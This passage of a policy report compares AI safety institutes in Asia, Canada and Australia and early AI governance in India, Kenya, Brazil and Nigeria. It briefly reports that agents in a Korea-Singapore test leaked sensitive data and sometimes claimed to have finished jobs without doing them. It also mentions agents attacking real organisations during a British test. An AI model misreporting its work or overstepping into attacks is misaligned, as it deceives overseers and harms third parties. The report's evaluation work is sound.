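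The delay can even help a state plan. When Britain's institute publishes what Mythos can do, a central bank in Peru learns what criminals may be able to do some months later with unfiltered open-weight models on their own machines. The bank can use that time to repair its systems and prepare a test, then run the test when an open-weight model of similar ability appears. The forecast will be rough, because open-weight models may catch up faster in some skills than in others.

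A team can't use open weights to learn how well a closed product's filters work, and developers may stop releasing new open models. Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, expects governments to tighten their control of frontier models and thinks China could eventually close its models too, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*. A testing team should keep its own copies of important open models. These will become outdated but remain useful for training staff and checking whether a new test gives sensible results.

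Bae's ministry plans to adapt models that Korea already has into a tool for finding software flaws, first for public bodies. He estimates that a Korean equivalent of Mythos would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and that the hardware alone would cost 3.5 trillion won ($2.37 billion). Korean developers currently get support worth roughly 500 to 735 chips. The same money would pay a five-person testing team in a middle-income state, at about $363,000 a year, for some 6,500 years. A state may have good industrial reasons to build a frontier model, but building one just to have a model to test would be very expensive.

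### What gives a state bargaining power?

Lim Jong-in of Korea University told Nam that Korea should use its strength in chip manufacturing to become a trusted partner of the United States and keep its access. AI companies need the chips, but Samsung, which makes them, was among the organisations that lost Mythos on 12 June. Threatening to withhold chips would also be difficult, since Samsung would lose sales and the American government could retaliate. Chips are more likely to get Korea considered when officials draw up a list of trusted partners than to prevent another order. Only a few other states, such as Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands, have comparable leverage.

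More countries can offer land, electricity and data centres. Chatham House doubts that this provides much protection, because hosting AI infrastructure has little to do with cyber defence and doesn't guarantee access to the best models in a crisis. It cites nationwide access to OpenAI's chatbot in the United Arab Emirates as an example of what a partner can get. This benefits users, but testers could have bought the same access from the public website.

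Offering companies a market seems to work better. The EU combines a large market with a law that lets officials inspect models, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered it access to their hacking models within weeks. Korea's agreement with Anthropic came a day after the company opened an office in Seoul, adding to those in Japan, India and Australia. A company that has just hired local staff to sell to banks has a reason to be on good terms with the government. India shows that a middle-income state's market can also attract companies if it is big enough. Ghana would find it harder to use its market as leverage alone, which is one argument for negotiating alongside its neighbours.

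Britain's advantage was mostly expertise. Skilled testers at its institute help developers by finding weaknesses they can fix before launch. Close relations with the United States surely help too, and the two effects can't be separated by looking at one country. But expertise is the only one of these advantages that a small state without chips or a large market can deliberately build, and it can start with open-weight models. A team from Singapore or Uruguay that publishes a good method for finding failures in agents gives developers a reason to contact it. Developers can still refuse access, and a tester that needs a company's goodwill may become reluctant to criticise it.

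These advantages mainly help persuade the developer, and in June the developer did not make the final decision. A state that wants reliable early access must also persuade the American government, and as of September it had not said publicly which foreign bodies, if any, it would accept. Even a well-connected institute should therefore plan some of its work around models it can keep.

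## What have the institutes in Singapore, Korea, Japan, Canada and Australia achieved?

The institutes in these five rich countries have published guides, free software and joint studies, but there is little public evidence that their work has changed a product or a government decision. They are all young and must rely mostly on persuasion. Schwab and colleagues found that governments in the twenty jurisdictions they studied had given almost no evaluation body the power to act on its findings.

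An institute without such powers succeeds when it changes what others do. For example, a developer might fix a flaw its own staff had missed, or a ministry might reject a chatbot that gives bad advice in Korean. Publishing guides, holding meetings and signing agreements can lead to such changes, but an institute can do plenty of all three without finding a new fault.

### Singapore starts from a university centre

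Singapore designated an existing organisation, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as its AI safety institute. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*, the centre works on testing with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for the digital economy. IMDA also develops policy and deals with foreign institutes.

The centre runs on a grant of S$50 million (roughly US$39 million) that began in October 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The grant also covers other research, such as ways for businesses to share data safely, and the centre aims to train 100 researchers in digital trust. Because the grant funds this other work and presumably excludes the cost of IMDA's own staff, it is a poor measure of what Singapore spends on testing advanced AI.

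The division of labour makes sense for a small country. The university's researchers can concentrate on testing because IMDA's staff draft policy and attend international meetings.

### From AI Verify to the starter kit

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released AI Verify, a toolkit companies use to test their own AI systems, in 2022, two years before the country had an institute. A company answers questions about how it manages its system, attaches supporting documents, and runs software tests for properties such as fairness and robustness. The toolkit then produces a report. It has no pass mark, so a company can complete the process even if its system treats women worse than men, as long as the report shows this.

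The first version was for models that sort or score things, such as loan applications. In 2024 IMDA added Project Moonshot, free software for testing language models. Testers can use it to run ready-made sets of questions and try hostile prompts.

Singapore then began testing whole products. In a 2025 pilot, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, which looks after the toolkit, paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers could seldom rely on ready-made test data, because each product had its own purpose and ways of failing. They found it useful to test the steps inside a product as well as its final answers.

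Suppose a hospital's chatbot answers patients' questions by searching the hospital's documents, passing what it finds to a language model, and filtering the model's reply. If it gives a patient the wrong dose, the cause may be an outdated leaflet, a bad search or the model itself. Testing the final answer reveals the mistake, but the hospital has to test each step to find out what to fix. If the British institute tested only the underlying model, it could miss the outdated leaflet.

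IMDA's 2026 starter kit puts these lessons into a form that an ordinary company can use. It covers risks such as invented facts, harmful content, leaked data and hostile prompts in applications built on language models. The institute followed the same approach that year when it published advice that evaluators should test products as well as models.

This is probably the most useful part of Singapore's record for other states outside the frontier, because the tools are free and can be used without a developer's permission. But the companies test themselves, and a company that finds something embarrassing has little reason to publish it. So the number of companies that use the kit would be a poor measure of success, and much less informative than the number that found a fault and changed the product before customers saw it.

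### Languages and agents

The institute's research is mostly about languages and agents, and it does much of this work with foreign partners. It worked with Japan to translate local safety tests into other languages, and with Canada to examine whether a model that judges other models' answers is consistent across languages. That consistency affects many of the comparisons in multilingual studies, because if the judge is stricter in Malay than in English, a model that behaves identically in both will seem less safe in Malay.

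Singapore has also looked for failures that English-speaking testers are unlikely to notice. Someone who grew up in Jakarta will recognise an insulting stereotype about an Indonesian ethnic group much faster than an engineer in San Francisco. In a red teaming challenge in late 2024, people from nine Asian countries tried to get culturally biased answers from four models from Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and the research programme AI Singapore. They succeeded both in English and in their own languages. The challenge is now a regular event, and Japan's institute brought private security companies to the January 2026 challenge.

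The institute also studies how AI affects users, in particular emotional dependency on chatbots and "cognitive offloading", the habit of leaving one's thinking to a machine. These are sensible subjects for a government that wants its population to use AI heavily. Researchers can study them without special access to a model, although they have to follow users for a long time to learn much.

Companies seem to value working with Singapore. IMDA agreed in June 2026 to work with Microsoft on AI safety, according to CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026). In October, Anthropic promised technical exchanges on evaluating its models, Koh (2026) reports in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*. But the institute's account of its work, which lists studies and partners, gives no example of a company changing a model because of the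 institute's findings.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's best-known contribution to research is a list of priorities for others to study, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). It came out of a meeting in April 2025, where Singapore's government brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from American and Chinese universities and staff of the leading AI companies. The committee behind the document included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, along with Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

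The document divides the field into three kinds of work. The first is measuring risks, for instance by finding out what a model can do and how reliable the tests are. The second is developing methods for building systems that do what people intend. The third is keeping control of systems in use, for instance by monitoring them and being able to stop them. These areas are meant to back each other up. If developers fail to train an unwanted behavior out of a model, testers may still find it, and if they miss it, people monitoring the system may notice in time.

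The document also identifies work that rivals could share. The United States and China will not exchange their best training methods, but both would benefit from a reliable way to tell whether a model is hiding an ability, and neither would gain much if the other's system escaped control.

Few governments could have hosted this meeting. Singapore has good relations with both Washington and Beijing, and American and Chinese researchers can travel there without attracting much suspicion at home. A middle-sized American ally or a country with no reputation in AI would have found it harder to host.

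The agreement itself is easy to overrate. The priorities cover most of what AI safety researchers were already doing, which must have made agreement easier. That breadth makes them less helpful to a ministry that has money for three researchers and must decide what to leave out. The participants also did not commit to paying for any of the work. The Consensus would count as a clear success if American and Chinese laboratories started a joint project because of it, but there is no public sign that they have.

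### Korea borrows its first staff

Korea's institute opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. It is part of ETRI, the state electronics and telecommunications laboratory, which lent it its first eight staff. Asia Business Daily reported that the institute planned to have 18 staff by January 2025 and eventually about 30. Britain's institute already had about 130, some of them reportedly earning 200 million won a year.

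The director, Kim Myung-joo, told reporters the institute would be "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency". He wanted it to help Korean AI companies sell abroad. Twenty-four companies, universities and research bodies joined a consortium around the institute on its opening day. They agreed to cooperate on safety frameworks, policy research and technology, according to Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub... 'AI Safety Research Institute' Opens*. The institute had only eight people to work with these partners, and the agreement committed its signatories to little.

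The Korean institute seems to have reached its planned size quickly. About 30 of its researchers joined 11 Americans from the State Department, two national laboratories and the American AI standards centre for a four-day workshop in January 2026. Korea AI Safety Institute's *[워크숍 업데이트] 인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026) describes the discussions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Koreans presented work on testing agents in sealed-off environments, on software that automatically writes dangerous test questions, and on detecting jailbreaks and deepfakes.

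Kim Myung-joo said in October 2025 that funding would increase sharply in 2026 and that he would use it for more testing and closer work with partners such as Scale AI. *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025) also reports his view that institutes around the world were shifting their focus from hypothetical threats to malicious use.

Borrowing staff from ETRI let the institute start work within weeks, with engineers who already knew how to run large projects. But ETRI exists to develop technology for Korean industry, and the science ministry that oversees it also runs a programme to build Korean foundation models, which the institute tests for safety. If one of those models did badly, the ministry would have a reason to keep the result quiet.

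### Forty-two tests and one detailed report

Until June 2026 the institute kept nearly all its results private. The main exception was its assessment of Kanana, a model from the Korean internet company Kakao, which it carried out with a Korean standards association. In May 2026 it published a list of 42 Korean and foreign models it had tested between January 2025 and April 2026. The list gave the subjects of the tests but no scores.

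The Korean institute tested 42 models in 16 months, or more than two a month. Britain's much larger institute had tested just over 30 by March 2026, after more than two years, so the average Korean test was probably much lighter. Light tests are fine, especially when a ministry mainly wants to know whether a product behaves acceptably in Korean, but the number of models tested is a poor measure of how much the institute has learned.

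People in the industry began to ask what the Korean institute was for. They suspected it was reluctant to publish results partly because they would show how far Korean models lagged behind American ones, as 이 (2026) reports in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*. On 15 June the institute released a detailed report on a joint test with Singapore, its first publication of this kind. The two institutes had given AI agents ordinary office instructions, with no attacker involved, and observed how the agents handled sensitive information.

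The agents sometimes looked up, forwarded or disclosed data that they should have left alone. Agents that did the task well did not always handle the data carefully. In many cases, an agent seemed to understand that information was sensitive but still mishandled it. Some also claimed to have finished a job without using the necessary tools.

The report is useful to anyone who designs tests, because it shows that evaluators have to check what an agent did rather than rely on the agent's own account. It is much less useful to a hospital choosing an agent, because it calls the models A, B and C, so the hospital learns that some well-known products leak data but not which ones to avoid.

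Kim Myung-joo says that the institute will now publish as much as it can unless the company concerned refuses, and that it may hide a model's name if the company asks. Companies with bad results have the most reason to refuse, so the published results will probably look better than the full set. The institute could avoid this bias for open-weight models, because it can test them without anyone's consent and could name them in its reports.

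### Testing before use

Two years after the institute opened, Kim Myung-joo said its main achievement was being able to look for risks before an AI service goes live. In an interview with 김 (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*, he cited its tests of the state-backed Korean models and its part in assessing AI for Kakao and the National Assembly before they used it.

This can be consistent with the science ministry's statement in August that none of the 42 evaluations had taken place before a model's release. A parliament can test its own service before launching it, even if the underlying model has been on sale for a year. For a state that doesn't develop frontier models, this may be the more valuable kind of early testing, because the National Assembly can postpone its own project without a foreign developer's agreement.

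If the test did lead the Assembly to restrict or delay its system, that would be good evidence of an effect. Kim Myung-joo described the assessments but gave no example of a corrected fault or a delayed launch. He also said the institute can't approve or stop a release. It provides evidence, and companies and ministries decide.

His plans for the next stage are more concerned with the public:

- A website, due in early 2027 at the earliest, will take reports from people whom AI has harmed. The institute will give them information or pass the case to the responsible authority.
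- Eighty volunteers have been looking for errors and risks in AI products since 12 November 2026. The institute checks their reports, uses them in its research and shares them with the companies.
- The institute has asked the government for a test facility with no connection to outside networks, which Korean companies could share.

The website's value will depend on what the responsible authorities do with the cases. The volunteers may be a cheap way to find what other testers miss, because 80 people who use AI every day will try things that never occur to 30 researchers. The closed facility would guard against the kind of accident Britain's institute had in July, when agents under test attacked real organisations.

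Kim Myung-joo also wants private firms to take over much of the specialised testing. Dangerous chemicals and teenagers' addiction to chatbots usually require different experts, and a small institute cannot employ both. He would like foreign governments to accept Korean test results so that companies don't have to repeat tests in every market.

### Could Korea test for both the United States and China?

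Korea's most ambitious idea is to examine AI systems that the United States and China will not let each other inspect. 김 (2026) reports in *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다* that the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of serious AI accidents, and that China had not yet given a clear answer.

Kim Myung-joo says Korea would volunteer if a third country had to check their systems. He calls this a hope and admits it is premature, because Korea would first need better frontier technology and better tests. He thinks Britain has the strongest evaluators, and his institute has spent two years trying to catch up with them. In August he told British officials that Korea would take an active part if several countries' institutes did the work together.

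A joint arrangement is more plausible than Korea acting alone, partly because China may not see Korea, an American ally, as neutral. For example, the US State Department convened the January workshop, which included a visit to Korea's defence research agency.

Korea could still begin without a treaty. The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so the institute can download them, and it can buy access to the American ones. If it ran the same tests on both and published each model's results by name, each side could see whether it was treated fairly. This would give people a public record to judge the institute by, though it would not prove that Korea could inspect a secret system.

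Park Ji-hwan, who runs the Korean company ThinkforBL, doubts that anyone can set good limits for AI before seeing how often it fails in practice. He compares this to blood pressure, where doctors learned from many patients at what level to start treatment. He thinks Korea would gain influence by trying out international standards in real factories and public services and reporting what went wrong. Jeon Jong-hong, a standards researcher at the Korean institute ETRI, adds that a company can write a document and call it a standard, but that doesn't give the document authority.

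### Japan coordinates and writes guides

Japan's institute has about as many people as Korea's but has used them very differently. Its secretariat is within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, and works with the Cabinet Office, 12 other ministries and agencies and five research organisations. The Japan AI Safety Institute had about 30 staff, including part-timers, in March 2026, according to its *National status report of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), which compares this with about 200 in Britain and about 60 each in the United States and the EU.

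The institute mostly produces guidance and tools. It has written guides to evaluation, red teaming, data quality and incident response. After trying the red teaming method on a prototype system, it revised that guide and added detailed procedures so that companies could repeat the method. In September 2025 it released free software for running tests based on the guides. About ten companies then joined a group to suggest improvements, and about 100 people attended a public meeting on the subject. More than 30 organisations take part in the institute's trials in areas such as robotics and health care.

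These numbers measure interest. The clearest sign of influence on government, though a modest one, is that the communications ministry's panel on AI security used the institute's survey of known attacks as a reference document. The institute also helps to run the committee that updates Japan's national AI guidelines for business, so its work has an established route into policy.

Japan's institute has not yet tested frontier models. It lists "the ability to evaluate by itself" among its future tasks. It plans to build a system for third-party evaluation, then use it to study how people could misuse frontier AI. In December 2025 the cabinet decided to double the institute's staff immediately. Three months later it still had about 30 staff, though the new budget year does not begin until April.

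The institute is unusually frank about its difficulties. AI specialists are scarce, and public-sector pay makes them harder to hire. Its partner organisations have different rules on handling information, and the many layers of management make it hard to react quickly. A coordinating body can draw on more expertise than it could afford to employ, but coordination requires many meetings.

### Canada pays researchers

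Canada placed its institute in its industry ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, which leads on policy and international work. Most of the research happens elsewhere, under two arrangements described in the ministry's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister. CIFAR, a Canadian research charity, awards grants to academics who propose their own projects, and the National Research Council, a government laboratory, carries out projects that the government chooses.

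Canada's institute opened in November 2024 with C$50 million (roughly US$36 million) over five years. It announced ten grants by June 2025 and added two larger research networks in November 2025. One studies fake evidence in Canadian courts, and the other studies AI models that treat speakers of minority dialects unfairly. The government also started 13 projects of its own, on subjects such as deepfakes, robots and autonomous agents.

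The court project is a good choice for a country outside the AI frontier. Canadian judges will have to deal with fabricated recordings whatever developers do, and no foreign institute will study Canadian rules of evidence. Canada also has many residents who speak languages that developers neglect, and it contributed tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to the International Network's joint work.

In June 2026 the government promised the institute C$50 million in a new national AI strategy, according to McLauchlan (2026) in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*. It is unclear whether this adds to the institute's original funding. If it does, its total budget has doubled.

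Canada's institute has published fewer results than its budget might suggest. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* dates the institute's first blog post to July 2026, twenty months after the launch. The post advises evaluators on how to report their results. The number of projects is evidence only that Canada has spent money, though it would be unfair to expect many findings yet, because grants take years to produce them.

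Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security in October 2026. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) says the two governments will explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests. They will send sensitive information through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. A ministry can join such an arrangement more easily than a university can, but the public is unlikely to see what the ministry learns from it.

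### Australia starts late

Australia belonged to the International Network for a year before it announced its own institute in November 2025. It set aside A$29.9 million (roughly US$20 million) and planned to open the institute within its industry department in early 2026, so the institute is too new to have much of a record.

In 2025 Australia contributed, without an institute, to both parts of the Network's joint test of AI agents. One part covered data leaks and fraud, and the other covered cyberattacks. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources credits the technical work to the national science agency's Data61 unit, the Gradient Institute, Mileva Security Labs and the University of New South Wales. A government with good researchers can therefore take part in international testing by paying or persuading them to help, and decide later whether it needs a permanent organisation.

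### Does the host matter?

| Country | Host | Size | Practical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | University centre, with a government agency | S$50 million from 2022, shared with other research | Tools for companies, and studies of languages and agents |
| Korea | State research laboratory | About 30 researchers | 42 models tested by April 2026, mostly without published results |
| Japan | Public technology agency, with many partners | About 30 staff, with a plan to double | Guides and free test software |
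| Canada | Industry ministry | C$50 million over five years, and C$50 million promised in 2026 | Research grants, 13 government projects and joint tests |
| Australia | Industry department | A$29.9 million | Joint tests by outside researchers in 2025 |

Korea and Japan make the most useful comparison because their institutes each had about 30 people in early 2026. Staff numbers therefore can't explain why Korea's had tested dozens of models while Japan's was still planning its own evaluations. Each institute largely did what its founders had designed it to do. Korea's grew out of an engineering laboratory, while Japan's government asked for a body that would bring ministries and companies together.

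A university host makes it easier to publish and to work with foreign academics, but it has no power over companies or ministries, which is why IMDA's role in Singapore's arrangement is so important. A state laboratory can provide engineers immediately, but it may share an interest in the success of the products it tests. A ministry is closest to decision-makers and can receive secret information, but it usually has to pay someone else to do the testing.

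Five cases are too few to show which host institution works best, since the countries also differ in money, talent and relations with AI developers. A middle-income state should probably put its first testers wherever it already has competent engineers and a manager who will protect the testers from other work. It also needs a named official in a ministry or regulator who has to respond to the testers' findings.

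### What did they find that others had missed?

The strongest candidate for an achievement is the Korean institute's study with Scale AI. *ROK-FORTRESS* found that general-purpose open-weight models complied with direct harmful requests more often in Korean than in English. A developer that tested only in English would have missed this. A Korean ministry that wants to save money by using an open-weight model now has a specific reason to add a filter.

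The joint study of data leaks is a weaker candidate, because other researchers had already seen agents mishandle information and claim to have done work they hadn't. Singapore's red teaming challenge probably found many biased answers that American testers would have missed, but these were examples of a known problem.

None of the five institutes has publicly documented finding a serious flaw in a named frontier model that the developer had missed and then fixed, or a company delaying a release on its advice. Such cases may exist, since a developer that gets a private warning has good reason to repair the flaw quietly, and an institute that depends on the developer's goodwill has little reason to publicize it. But a government cannot justify an institute's budget indefinitely with successes that are kept secret.

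The institutes could improve the evidence with little extra work. For each serious finding, they could record which version they tested, when they told the company, and whether the fault was still there in the next version. They could publish the totals each year, even if the companies insisted on not being named. A legislator could judge an institute's value far better from the share of reported faults that developers fixed (say, 12 of 20) than from the number of models it tested.

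## What have middle-income states built so far?

India has an AI safety institute but is not a member of the International Network. Kenya, which has been a member since the Network first met in November 2024, has no institute. Brazil has neither an institute nor membership, although binding rules on AI already apply to its courts and political campaigns. There is no public evidence that any of the three has a government team that regularly tests frontier models.

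The World Bank classes India, Kenya and Nigeria as lower-middle-income economies and Brazil, Malaysia and South Africa as upper-middle-income. In all six, announcements are a poor guide to what exists. A minister can announce an institute before it has any money, and a funded institute may not yet have hired anyone who knows how to run a test. Even a fully staffed institute may not yet have produced anything a hospital or bank can use.

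### India spreads the work across universities

India's electronics ministry announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in early 2025. NeGD (2025), the ministry's e-governance division, describes a hub-and-spoke design. Universities, companies and other partners join a central hub and take on research projects that use Indian data and suit the country's languages and social conditions.

India calls each partner's unit a cell. Universities and public research bodies can apply to host one, according to IndiaAI, the government programme behind the institute. The institute then gives each cell work that fits its expertise and can change that work as AI changes.

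This design suits India better than most countries because India has so many engineering schools. One cell could look for deepfakes in Tamil while another checks what a chatbot tells farmers in Marathi. But the hub also needs experts to decide which tests matter most, notice when a cell has done poor work, and turn a dozen separate studies into advice a ministry can follow.

India's research began before its institute did. In December 2024 the government told parliament about its first eight projects, on subjects such as biased AI, tools for auditing algorithms, and machine unlearning, which means making a trained model forget particular data (Rajya Sabha, 2024). A second round opened that month and drew more than 400 proposals. Ten months later, Press Information Bureau (2025) announced that a committee had chosen five.

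Tech Observer lists the five. Three are about detecting deepfakes, one is about gender bias in language models for agriculture, and one is a tool for finding security weaknesses in language models. The last is the closest to what Britain's institute does.

India's AI programme has a five-year budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (about $1.2 billion; a crore is ten million rupees). The government's original breakdown gave ₹20.46 crore (about $2.4 million), or 0.2 per cent of the total, to "safe and trusted AI". If the 13 projects shared all of it, each would get about $185,000, with nothing left for the institute's own staff. One consortium building Indian language models received ₹988 crore (*IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India’s Big AI Build*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), which is 48 times the whole safety allocation.

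The institute has some money and a growing list of partners, but it has produced few results so far. In March 2026, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described the institute's tools and frameworks as under development.

India has also decided against a general AI law for now. The electronics ministry's governance guidelines of November 2025 rely on existing laws and voluntary measures. They propose a group to coordinate ministries, an expert committee to advise it and a national database of AI incidents. The safety institute would do the technical work, and regulators such as the central bank would remain responsible for AI in their own fields. These regulators will need the kind of evidence the cells can produce, but the guidelines don't oblige anyone to act on it. India's binding rules are narrower, such as the requirement that social media platforms promptly remove deepfakes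 and misinformation.

In February 2026 Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first in the series that began at Bletchley Park to take place in a middle-income country. India's electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had written in a foreword to the safety report by Bengio and colleagues that AI safety in India and the global South is closely tied to inclusion and "institutional readiness". He also asked for fair access to computing power and data.

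At the summit, leading developers promised to improve their tests in more languages and to share anonymised statistics about how people use AI. Both promises are voluntary. If the developers publish results for Hindi or Bengali, the cells could check them.

### Kenya has a seat but few testers

Kenya's seat in the International Network was a diplomatic success. According to Opoku's *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*, President William Ruto appointed Philip Thigo as special envoy on technology in March 2024, the first such post in Africa. Eight months later, Kenya was the only African country among the Network's founders. Opoku thinks other African governments should follow its example. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count Singapore as the only other member from the global South.

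Membership has given Kenyans some practice in testing. Kenya took part in the Network's joint test of safeguards in ten languages, including Kiswahili. At the founding meeting, its delegates also joined two days of technical discussions on subjects such as synthetic content and the testing of foundation models, Kenya News Agency reports.

Money and permanent staff to support Kenya's seat in the Network are much harder to find. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reported that no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute or office, although Kenya had joined the Network the year before. Without a team at home, Thigo and his colleagues have no one to act on most of what they hear at the Network's meetings.

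Kenya made more agreements and announcements in 2026. *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (Capital FM, September 2026) quoted Thigo as saying that talks on AI safety had gained momentum since Ruto discussed it with France's president, Emmanuel Macron, at a summit in Nairobi. Kenya also signed a declaration with Anthropic on responsible AI and research, days after the company named Kenya in a report on threats (Whitehead, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*, 2026). To turn the declaration into a joint test in Kiswahili, Kenya would need testers to run its half.

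Whitehead's *Kenya Committee Proposes National Framework to Counter AI-Enabled Cyber Threats and Deepfakes* (2026) reports that a Kenyan government technical committee proposed a national framework in early December against AI-enabled cyber threats, including deepfakes. The framework, too, is only a proposal so far.

### What Kenya's AI bill would require

Kenyan Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill would create a powerful regulator. The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026) sets out the bill's four levels of risk. Systems that pose severe threats would be illegal unless regulations allow them. The high-risk level covers systems used in health care, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration.

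Suppose a start-up in Nairobi sells an app that uses a language model to advise farmers about pests. Agriculture is on the high-risk list, so the company would have to:

- assess the app's risks and its effects on human rights before launch, and reduce the risks it finds
- make the app's decisions traceable and explainable
- document its data and protect the app against attacks
- keep a record of inputs and outputs for five years, according to Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office*
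- assess the effect on jobs, if there is one

Skipping the risk assessment could bring a fine of up to five million shillings (about $39,000), two years in prison, or both. Company directors who knew about the offence and failed to take proper care would also be guilty.

A new AI Commissioner would enforce the bill, with powers to inspect systems and records, demand information from providers and impose fines. The bill lists 16 functions for the Commissioner's office, though one of them, keeping a public register of high-risk systems, appears twice. The others include auditing AI systems, investigating complaints, writing standards, running supervised trials for start-ups, advising county governments and teaching the public about AI. Giving a small new office so many functions would invite what Pritchett and colleagues call isomorphic mimicry, in which an institution looks capable without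 being able to do its job.

Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill had its first reading in April and was still waiting for its second in August, according to Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026). The Senate's technology committee rejected the bill in October 2026. *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the committee thought the heavy fines, criminal liability and constant paperwork would drive local developers out of a young market. Most of these developers are low-margin start-ups that adapt open-source tools. In December, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that the committee had recommended that legislation wait for a national AI policy.

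The committee's point about the start-ups is reasonable. A pest app and a police system that identifies suspects would fall into the same risk level, even though a mistake by the police system can put an innocent person in jail. Bengio and colleagues think that fewer than 10 per cent of people probably use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, so Kenya may have some time to get its rules right.

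But shelving the whole bill also shelves the power to inspect. Ngugi notes that the Data Protection Act of 2019 gives Kenyans only partial protection. On 6 February 2026 the High Court issued an order in response to an urgent petition, which argued that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatens rights such as privacy and equality (iAfrica). Parliament could pass the inspection power first and apply it only to systems that public bodies use. This would affect few start-ups and give evaluators access to the welfare and health records they need.

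### Brazil's bill waits while its courts make rules

Brazil's Senate has gone further than Kenya's. It approved an AI bill on 10 December 2024, after receiving nearly 200 amendments (Brasil de Fato, 2024). The bill also has four levels of risk. It would ban weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement, as well as systems that predict crimes. High-risk systems, for instance in health care, would have to meet requirements for transparency, safety and human supervision.

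According to BSB Capital, the bill would have Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, coordinate a system of existing regulators. The ANPD already has some experience with large AI developers. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI. It let the company resume about two months later, after Meta agreed to inform users better and make it easier for them to object.

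A second bill, from the president, would put a council above the ANPD. In the text that IAB Nacional (2026) reproduces, the council would approve guidelines for the ANPD and the other regulators to carry out. It would also set policy for economic and technological development. A council with both jobs may hesitate to approve a guideline that slows a favoured Brazilian company.

Brazil's main AI bill has been in the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, since 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, 2023, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*). A special committee held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025, which the independent research group Data Privacy Brasil (2025) has analysed. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote until he could reach an agreement with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). A month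 later Congress postponed the vote again, until after the October elections. By 1 October the Chamber had attached 37 other proposals to the bill (Senado Notícias, 2026, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*).

In 2025 Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, adopted a resolution on AI in the judiciary without waiting for Congress to legislate. Courts must sort their AI tools by risk and keep them under human supervision. They may not use tools that predict crimes from people's personality or behaviour.

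Brazil's Superior Electoral Court acted first, and its rules affect far more people. In February 2024 it banned deepfakes from election campaigns and required campaigns to label other AI-generated material. A candidate who uses a deepfake can be disqualified or lose office. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) describes the court's demands on companies for the 2026 elections as immediate and severe.

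Brazil has done better than many richer countries at regulating deepfakes in elections. Brazil and South Korea both ban them during campaigns, while the United States and Britain held national elections in 2024 without a comparable national rule. Brazil could act quickly because its electoral court writes detailed rules for each election and also judges the disputes. Few countries have a court with both powers, so the method is hard to copy. A strict rule also doesn't prove that voters saw fewer fakes. Somebody would have to count the fakes that circulated and measure how quickly they came down.

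The table sorts the main efforts of the three countries by how far they have got.

| | India | Kenya | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced or drafted | Incident database | AI Commissioner, African safety initiative | AI law, council above the ANPD |
| Funded | 13 research projects | Research, mostly with foreign money | Oversight, with under 0.5% of the national AI plan |
| Staffed | Research teams at partner institutions | Special envoy, university AI centre | ANPD, electoral court |
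| Working | Research, duties for social media platforms | Part in a joint language test | Rules for elections and courts |

Brazil's most advanced efforts came from bodies that already had staff and legal powers. This is common elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues found that four in five of the bodies governing AI in the twenty jurisdictions they studied have mandates older than general-purpose AI. The drawback is that these bodies mostly regulate how people use AI. Brazil's central bank could not learn from any of the country's working rules whether a new model can break into a payment system.

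### Nigeria, Malaysia and South Africa

Nigeria's House of Representatives merged four AI bills and passed them at second reading on 3 December 2024. Okolo and Raji examined one of the four, which requires risk assessments and respect for principles such as fairness and privacy but does not define levels of risk and includes few technical requirements. Schwab and colleagues, by contrast, rank Nigeria's drafts among the most demanding for AI providers in their sample. They wrote more than a year later, so they may have assessed newer drafts. Nigeria could pass a demanding bill without being able to enforce it.

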